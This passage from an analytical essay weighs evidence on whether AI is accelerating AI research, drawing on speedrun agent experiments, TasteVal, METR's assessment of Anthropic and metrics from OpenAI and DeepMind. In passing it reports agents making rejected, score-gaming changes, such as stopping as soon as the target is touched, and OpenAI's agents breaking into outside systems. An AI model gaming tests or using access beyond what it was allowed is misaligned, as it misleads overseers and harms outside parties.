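These trends imply that each recent doubling of efficiency has come with a gain of only about 15% in the final score. The comparison is rough, because both trends have wide error margins and scores on different tasks have no common unit. But it is what we would expect if newer models were moving up the same S-curve much sooner, while the highest point they reached rose only slowly. Newer models do, however, keep improving for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the first 30 hours of processor time, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1.

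Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model search the literature and sort 540 of the final solutions by originality:

| Kind of solution | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Followed an existing recipe and adjusted its settings | Most common among the less efficient attempts |
| Composed | Combined published parts in a new way | Most common among attempts at least half as efficient as the expert |
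| Modified | Changed the structure of a published part | Rare before GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Invented | Added a part that does not exist in the literature | None |

A check of about 1,600 other experiments, all from the most efficient attempts, found no inventions either. The human experts also invented nothing; 20% of their solutions were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A task that lasts 40 processor-hours may not reward invention, so the finding is weak evidence on whether AI is less inventive than people. It does show that the recent surge in efficiency came from refining and combining known methods.

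Real research also rarely comes with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts were not tested on this harder version and might have done worse on it too.

Another test is relevant to whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which raised its efficiency by an estimated 38% and its total cost by 53%. The interval for the change in efficiency runs from a 14% loss to slightly more than double, so the result only weakly supports the idea that a company could make up for scarce chips with more AI labour.

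### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun offers a much longer record. In this public contest, people train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, making training 31 times as fast.

METR (2026) classified all 77 records by where the idea came from and how deep it was. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work made it 3.0 times as fast, and ideas invented for the speedrun made it 1.6 times as fast. These factors multiply to give the total speed-up, apart from a small rounding error. Deeper changes contributed a factor of only about 1.5, while shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times as fast. One record, for instance,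 made training 30% faster mainly by switching to a newly released library.

Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Contributors apparently ran out of existing ideas to borrow and had to come up with their own, which took more work. In its later study, METR estimated the hours of work each record took by interviewing two leading contributors and having a language model estimate the rest. Each 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour before the nineteenth record and has cost about $2,500 since then.

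Within that later period, however, the hours of work needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same while the training time halved. In Jones's equation, that would put β, the fishing-out effect, close to zero and r far above 1. METR doubts that the hours needed would stay stable over a wider range, and the earlier twelvefold rise is a good reason to doubt it. The hours are also uncertain, and they leave out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records. An estimate of r from the speedrun would depend heavily on where the analyst started counting.

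A pause in progress can also be mistaken for the top of an S-curve. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, after contributors had already applied a long list of improvements. It then fell by a fifth in three months.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. All four were shallow or moderate changes based on existing ideas, though one system found that the software had been ignoring a setting for months. METR points out that four recent human records picked at random might look much the same. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded the AI records or how closely people guided the systems.

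### What $10,000 buys

METR removed some of this uncertainty by running six models on the speedrun without human help. Each started from the seventy-eighth record and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 cut training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve.

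METR summarises each run by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which people begin to give better value than the agent. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, but they are sensitive to the estimated price of human labour. If a 1% improvement takes $10,000 of human labour instead of $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 rises from $3,300 to $14,400. METR also says its agents wasted money on experiments, but thinks cheaper experiments would not have helped them progress much further.

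The speedrun's maintainer reviewed ten changes made by the two best models:

| Verdict | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Good optimisation | 3 | Loading training data more efficiently |
| Acceptable, but less general | 4 | Freezing some small parameters near the end of training |
| Rejected | 3 | Stopping as soon as the model touches the target score |

The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them different combinations of the same few settings.

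These runs started from code that people, and to a small extent other agents, had already improved for two years. Even an agent that could find every easy improvement in new code might find few left in this code. The experiment also provides no evidence about people and agents working together.

### Longer runs

Newer models went further in a larger experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026). The company ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun that fixes the network design and the training data. Contestants may change only the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters) and related settings, and they try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. The agents started at 3,290 steps with no internet access. The best claimed human result was 2,600 steps.

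The table gives the average number of steps that five of the best runs saved per day, calculated from their results after 24 hours and at the end:

| Model | First day | Each later day | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 37 | 2,726 after 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 66 | 2,920 after 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 75 | 2,930 after 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 81 | 3,018 after 3.0 days |
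| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 23 | 3,042 after 6.1 days |

Every run slowed down. Fable 5 needed nearly eight more days to gain as much again as it had on its first day. Luck explains part of the contrast between the first day and later ones, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs of a model and continued only the one that looked most promising after a day. But two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, which is too little to explain Fable 5's slowdown.

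This kind of slowdown is not evidence against sustained acceleration. The same AI model did the research throughout each run, and the standard model predicts that progress will slow with a fixed research workforce even when r is well above 1. The difference between AI models is more relevant to the feedback loop. Opus 5 got almost as far in one day as the older Opus 4.8 did in three. But the loop also requires the agents' discoveries to help build the next Opus, and Prime Intellect did not measure how much they would.

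Prime Intellect reports that nearly all the models found the same winning changes, and that the best ones stood out for testing more carefully rather than for having noticeably better ideas. They repeated borderline experiments, removed parts that no longer helped and returned to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. No run produced a fundamentally new method.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) had tested originality more directly in May. Two agents did about 10,000 training runs and cut the step count to 2,930, beating a human record of 2,990, largely by tuning and combining methods that people had recently posted. In a separate stage, when every idea had to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the starting point. However, the agents ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are older than the best models in the August experiment,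 and many human researchers would also get stuck if they couldn't borrow ideas.

### Loops of small changes

Both experiments resemble autoresearch, a system that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent changes a training program, runs it, keeps the change if the result improves, and repeats. The agent made about 20 changes to a small language model in around two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the same changes also worked on a somewhat larger model, cutting its training time by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran the system overnight on a company model and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments. These totals do not show how quickly the gains shrank, and Fortune describes the changes in Karpathy's run as "tweaks".

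Evolutionary program search keeps a population of programs instead of one. A language model rewrites them, an automatic test scores the results, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. METR lists it among the systems that have sped up kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor.

A larger population of programs makes it easier to escape a dead end, because a slightly worse program can survive and lead to a better one. But evolutionary search works well only when a test is quick and takes little compute, such as timing a kernel, which a computer can do in seconds. It could therefore miss a successor to the transformer whose advantage appears only at large scale.

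### How strong is the loop?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer and futurist Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the evidence points to sharply diminishing returns. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of other technologies. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, and he sees no sign yet of runaway acceleration.

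Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall, with a gain of 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index when 15% would be enough. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, calls the case cogent but says it rests on many assumptions.

One of them is the choice of axes. Diminishing returns often follow a power law:

performance = constant × effort^k

Each doubling of performance then takes more effort than the last, even in the cases that lead to an explosion. The exponent k equals r only if "effort" means cumulative research and "performance" means the amount of research work that AI software does on a given chip. If a study instead measures effort in money or training compute and performance by a test score, k can be far below 1 while r is above 1, or the reverse.

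TasteVal shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The models have recently doubled their performance every three months on one axis and every 14.6 months on the other. These doubling times differ by a factor of almost five, even though they come from the same attempts, and that gap is as large as the lower end of Naam's shortfall. Neither measure is clearly the right one. Efficiency with experiments is closer to what the feedback loop depends on, but it would stop being useful on a method that could not be improved further.

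Jaffe and Sherburn applied their faster trend to two existing models, and warn that the results are naive extrapolations. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, each point on the index would make computing power for experiments about 15% more productive because the experiments would be better designed, an effect that the original figure of 9% was not meant to include. If AI ran everything, the loop would then sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues give for the benefits of more capable AI researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and if experiments also took more than about 30% of spending, it would not sustain itself anywhere in the range.

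The second is the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Better research taste alone might make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last, and the model's probability of this rises from 51% to 88%. That calculation also assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as it gets better at designing experiments, an assumption TasteVal does not test.

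The new figures weaken Naam's conclusion but do not refute it. They depend on a trend less than a year old, measured on small tasks that can be scored quickly and reliably. Large AI companies also run many experiments at once, whereas TasteVal allows one at a time. In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam also doubts that many agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains.

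### Choosing the problem

All of these tests give the agent a problem and a way of measuring success. Everyone starts from the same method, and the score shows how much they improve it. This makes the tests well suited to estimating returns inside a sub-paradigm, but poorly suited to showing whether AI could find the next sub-paradigm. For example, Prime Intellect's rules would not have allowed an agent to enter a replacement for the transformer.

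A narrow contest can produce something more widely useful. The third speedrun record introduced Muon, an optimiser that developers later used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. A person invented it, and it improved the training of existing networks rather than replacing them. A comparable discovery by an AI agent would be strong evidence that AI can do more than tune, but not that it can start a new paradigm.

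To do that, a researcher has to decide which unproven direction deserves months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. The proposals concerned safety rather than making AI more capable, and nobody carried them out to see which would succeed. Agreement with experts may also be the wrong target when the question is what comes after the current method, because experts can agree on a wrong answer, as those who expected X-rays to replace optical lithography did in the 1980s.

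## What AI companies have measured in their own research

Researchers inside AI companies choose their own problems and have far more computing power than these tests allow. Several companies now publish figures on how AI has changed their work. Some describe inputs to research, such as how much code AI writes or how many tasks it leads. Others describe the output, which is how fast the company's models become more capable. Rising inputs don't prove that progress has sped up, because a company can write ten times as much code without finding any more improvements.

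### Code

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, the news site Infobae reported. The share was 80% in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These percentages don't measure who decided what the code should do. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves.

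According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. In the securities filing, the figure for the third quarter is over 45 times the 2024 level. If the two figures are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold within a few months. No published measure shows progress in Anthropic's models speeding up by nearly that much.

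Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code still implies that coding agents more than double what a researcher achieves. The estimate depends on how important code is in research. Suppose research output is a weighted product of code and everything else, with code given a weight of one-third. Eight times the code then doubles output, because 8^(1/3) is 2. If code has a weight of one-sixth, output rises by only about 40%.

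### Tasks that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides a broader measure that covers research and development as a whole. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

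IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of work, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of work.
4. A separate Claude model rated each one on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general request and people only supervise.

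Claude both investigated and graded its own contribution, so a shared bias could affect both steps. The share of work counted as led by Claude can also change faster than the work itself, because a small increase in Claude's contribution to a task can move the whole task into that share. A rise from under 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude did 26 times as much research.

### OpenAI's agents

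In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the staff. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000. These figures measure how long the agents ran and what they would have cost, but eight hours of unsuccessful work still count as a full workday.

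Two other metrics come closer to measuring results. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly, so agents may not account for the whole increase. Agents also succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them. But over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

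OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will increasingly limit the pace, as in Tadepalli's model. OpenAI says its findings fit a widespread impression among staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, but does not estimate by how much.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure the output is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no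 payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast in the latest year as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that an assessor can grade.

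METR's main measure was Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. Its analysts compared the slope of the scores before and after October 2025. They dated each model from when most employees could use it, so the record includes models that Anthropic never released. The estimates vary considerably:

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's previous estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 times |
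| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The first figure comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks that, without the internal models, one could still explain the record as a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, with no lasting change in pace.

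The 95% interval covers only errors in the models' scores. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes mostly from different assumptions about how hard the test tasks are relative to one another, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

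The estimate also depends on when the faster period is assumed to have begun. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, gives two of Anthropic's calculations from the spring. If the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, the pace rose by a factor of 4.28. The second calculation relies on very few models after the change, so one good model can make the trend line far too steep.

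### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, progress at twice the earlier pace would fall to about 1.2 times that pace without AI assistance. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. That fits nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning around then.

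Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

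A twelvefold gain for researchers and a doubled pace for models may seem to contradict each other, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both could be true. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
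2. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important in finding better algorithms, labour must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months researchers need still more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra suggests a figure of about 10.

The required increase in labour depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If that weight is only one-third, as in the estimate from OpenAI's research budget, labour must increase by the cube of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 8 to 27 times as much labour.

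People outside Anthropic have doubted such large gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took an earlier claim of a fourfold gain to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and considered that very unlikely. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos Preview. METR's findings are evidence that AI help has since become more important, but they don't show that either doubt about the spring gains was wrong.

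### The redacted evidence

Readers cannot check much of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and most of METR's reasons for crediting AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

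Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

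The redacted figures matter most for the question of diminishing returns. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But without the redacted figures, outsiders can't estimate r from Anthropic's experience or tell how close a bottleneck might be.

Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed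 the company's early warning threshold in July.

By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. But the threshold compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, whereas METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warns that this may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If it was, twice that average may be less than twice the fastest earlier rate.

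### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

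But in an interview published on 29 November, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, The News International reported.

Both statements can be true. AI could be supplying some of the extra research effort that DeepMind needs each year to hold its pace, which would make it a major factor in the gains even though the index rose no faster than before. The interview may also have covered newer models than the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant "recent gains" to include improvements that the index misses. An executive's general statement is weaker evidence of acceleration than a measured change in pace.

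The difference between DeepMind and Anthropic is harder to explain, because neither company's index is open to outsiders in full. Several explanations are possible:

- **The baseline.** Each company compares its progress with its own past. DeepMind could be improving as fast as Anthropic and still report no acceleration if it had been faster to begin with.
- **The tests.** An index that contains many coding tasks will rise faster if that is where a company's models are improving most. METR's estimate for Anthropic dropped to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, so the choice of comparison could account for much of the gap.
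- **The use of AI.** Anthropic may have handed over more of its research. Its 26% and DeepMind's 88% can't settle this, because one describes research tasks that Claude leads and the other describes code changes that involve people.

The dates alone are less likely to explain the difference. Both reports cover the period up to about October 2026, and METR places the start of Anthropic's faster progress a year earlier. But if AI made most of its contribution in the last few months, a company that adopted agents slightly later could still have a steady index. Kavukcuoglu's statement would be consistent with that explanation, but also with a company whose progress had not accelerated.

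### Friction

Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argued in March 2026 that friction would greatly weaken AI self-improvement. His main reasons were that AI can automate only a narrow part of research, that computing power is limited, and that organisations that build large models are complicated. On this view, AI can make researchers much more productive without causing an intelligence explosion, because part of each gain is lost before it reaches the next model.

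The later figures are most relevant to the first point. AI now takes part in nearly all the kinds of research work that Anthropic measured, so the range of work it can help with is no longer narrow. At OpenAI, researchers increasingly used agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs as well as for writing code, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Lambert's point therefore still applies to the work that people would have to hand over last.

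AI may already be improving at some of the judgement that research requires. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude and human researchers each chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. However, choosing the next step within a project is easier than choosing which project is worth a year of work.

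METR found that training compute did not grow unusually fast, so a company can double its pace without sharply increasing the size of its training runs. This fits Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress. But Anthropic's experiments may have used much more computing power each month, and OpenAI's certainly had more available.

OpenAI reports that new security rules in August cut the computing power assigned to certain experiments with its Astra models by 59% in a week. Its researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, making up about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other uses for scarce chips, as Lambert would expect.

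The evidence on organisational complexity is mixed. Agents have removed some friction at OpenAI, where one team stopped holding its help sessions because so few researchers came. But OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after its agents broke into outside systems, and then had to rebuild its working methods. More capable agents may cause more such delays. Friction could also explain the gap between a twelvefold gain for Anthropic's staff and a doubled pace for its models, though Cotra's calculation produces a gap of that size from experiments and harder ideas alone.

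The doubled pace is evidence against the view that friction would keep AI's effect on research speed small. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The doubled pace does not refute Lambert, because he did not deny that AI would speed up research.

### One rise in the growth rate

If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it could double again, hold steady or fall back. Cotra warns that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration would predict superintelligence within a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments, but does not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

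A one-year average can hide which of these paths a company is on. In the invented example below, a company's models used to gain 4 points a quarter on an index, or 16 a year. The example shows three ways they could gain twice as many, 32 points, in the next year.

| Path | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at the new pace | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Still speeding up | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 32 |
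| Falling back | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 32 |

A straight line drawn through each year's scores would have almost the same slope in all three cases. With only a few models a year and some error in each score, an analyst would struggle to tell the cases apart.

Anthropic's real scores also leave open whether progress is still accelerating. In the spring, the company placed the change in pace at Opus 4.5 and estimated the new pace at 1.86 times the old one. METR's estimate in the autumn was 1.9 times. The ratio hardly changed in that half year, which suggests a steady new pace. But released Claude models gained 3.2 points a month between June and September, well above the 2.4 a month in the spring estimate. That could be a further acceleration, or it could reflect which models Anthropic happened to release in those months.

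Meanwhile, the reported gain in staff productivity rose from about 4 times with Mythos Preview to about 12 times in October. Both numbers are very rough, but Cotra's third step would produce this combination of a growing contribution from AI and a nearly steady pace.

A doubled pace therefore fits both outcomes. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it. The company was still handing work over to Claude, and growth should rise during that period in either case. If r is below 1, the pace could double again as Claude takes over the remaining work, then slow down once Claude leads all of it.

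## Measurements that would tell the two outcomes apart

Growth should rise in either case while AI takes over the work, so the two outcomes will look different only later, when little work is left to hand over. Any forecast made before then depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic thinks its trends are unlikely to turn into S-curves, because no flattening is visible so far. The absence of flattening is weak evidence, since the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

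### Why past returns settle so little

Ord shows that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from returns over a finite range without strong assumptions about the form of the curve. The argument divides the climb in capability into small steps and adds up the time each one takes:

total time = sum of (size of step ÷ speed of progress at that level)

Capability reaches infinity by some date only if an endless climb takes a finite total time. Any limited stretch of the climb takes a finite time in either case, so even a precise measurement of one stretch can't settle the question. Progress that is slow now could become much faster later, or the reverse.

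The standard model avoids this problem by assuming that r is the same on every stretch, so a measurement on one applies to all. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. The pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed at those levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, but the past record can't show that r would stay that high.

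Ord still counts an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 as some evidence against one. He also recommends looking at whether returns have been changing and how far and how fast generation times can fall.

Sustained acceleration is a weaker claim than a singularity, since it concerns a long but finite range. Measurements can test it more directly, provided they cover a good part of that range. How much data this takes depends on how far r is from 1. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes 30 days. In the simple model with constant r, the fifth doubling would take:

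| r | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 480 days |
| 0.95 | 35 days |
| 1.05 | 26 days |
| 2 | 7.5 days |

An analyst could tell the top and bottom rows apart almost at once. But if r is close to 1, a 15% error in each doubling time could hide the difference even after software had become 32 times as efficient.

### Scales that can go to infinity

Some measures of AI can accelerate without limit while ability does not. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which is how long a system works on average before making a mistake. If that time rises from 10 hours to 100 and then to 1,000, the share of hour-long tasks the system completes without a mistake rises from about 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. A system that never failed would have an infinite time between failures, but it would only be doing the same tasks perfectly.

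METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, whose longest tasks take people 16 hours. A system with an infinite horizon might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. Effective compute can mislead in the same way, because a model with unlimited computing power might still do poorly at work that has no checkable answer. A percentage score has the opposite fault, since it must flatten as it nears 100% even if the system keeps getting better at harder work.

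The growth rate also depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings. Ord notes that switching to a logarithm can't create or remove a singularity, but progress can keep accelerating without reaching one, so anyone who claims that progress is accelerating needs to justify their choice of scale. Nobody has a good measure of the most relevant quantity, the amount of useful research that AI does on a given stock of chips, so analysts rely on several imperfect measures.

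### Growth after the handover

The most direct test is whether the growth rate keeps rising after AI's share of the work stops rising. It should keep rising if acceleration is sustained, but level off or fall if the speed-up was one-off.

New methods could confuse this test, as happened on a smaller scale with the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. That speed-up came well before AI led much of the research. If another method with as large an effect arrived just after full automation, growth would speed up again, and people could easily mistake this for a self-sustaining loop. The test becomes convincing only if growth keeps speeding up through several methods.

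A deliberate slowdown could mislead in the other direction. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Pachocki has since proposed that companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan says each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. If companies kept such promises, their growth would level off for reasons unrelated to r.

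The share of automated work may also stop rising before all of the work is automated. If researchers keep finding new tasks that only people can do, AI's share could settle at 70%, and the growth rate measured then would be that of a partly automated company.

### The chain of methods

A company could test whether a chain of S-curves is accelerating by recording each method's gain before it flattened, the months it lasted, and the research it took, including failed experiments and the work of finding the method. Under sustained acceleration, the gains would keep exceeding the rise in research needed, and each method would take less time than the one before. After a one-off speed-up, later methods would take at least as long as the one before or bring smaller gains.

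Companies have published part of this record. Pretraining loss measures only one method and leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, adds that a company can change its score by adjusting the training recipe or the test format. Each company also tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. Kaplan wants to combine loss with other measures, including overall capability and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others.

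None of these curves includes the cost of the research behind it. The end of a curve is also hard to date, as the revival of pretraining in 2026 showed.

Researchers would need to measure separately how long it takes, after one method's gains flatten, for the next method to take off. These waits should keep getting shorter if AI speeds up the discovery of new methods as well as the refinement of existing ones, and may stay the same if it speeds up only refinement. OpenAI provides one rough baseline from the period when people led the research. About 18 months passed between the start of the flat stretch in pretraining and the first reasoning model. Seeing a pattern would take at least two more waits, which might last 9 and 4.5 months if waits were shrinking.

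Someone who already knows when a successor arrived can choose a date for the earlier method's flattening that makes the wait between the two look long or short. It would be better to define flattening beforehand, for example as gains staying below half their earlier pace for six months. Methods can also overlap, as several do in AI today, and then there may be no wait to measure.

### Generation times

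Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Doubling times would not be enough, because a loop that doubles capability every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two months, but the second gives researchers half as many chances to build on their results.

Generation times should fall during the handover in both cases, so a fall does not by itself distinguish the outcomes. Suppose successive generations take 8, 4, 2, 2 and 2 months, and each improves on the last by the same proportion. The growth rate quadruples and then stays level. An observer who saw only the first three generations would probably expect it to keep rising. From the third generation on, progress would keep accelerating only if the gain per generation grew.

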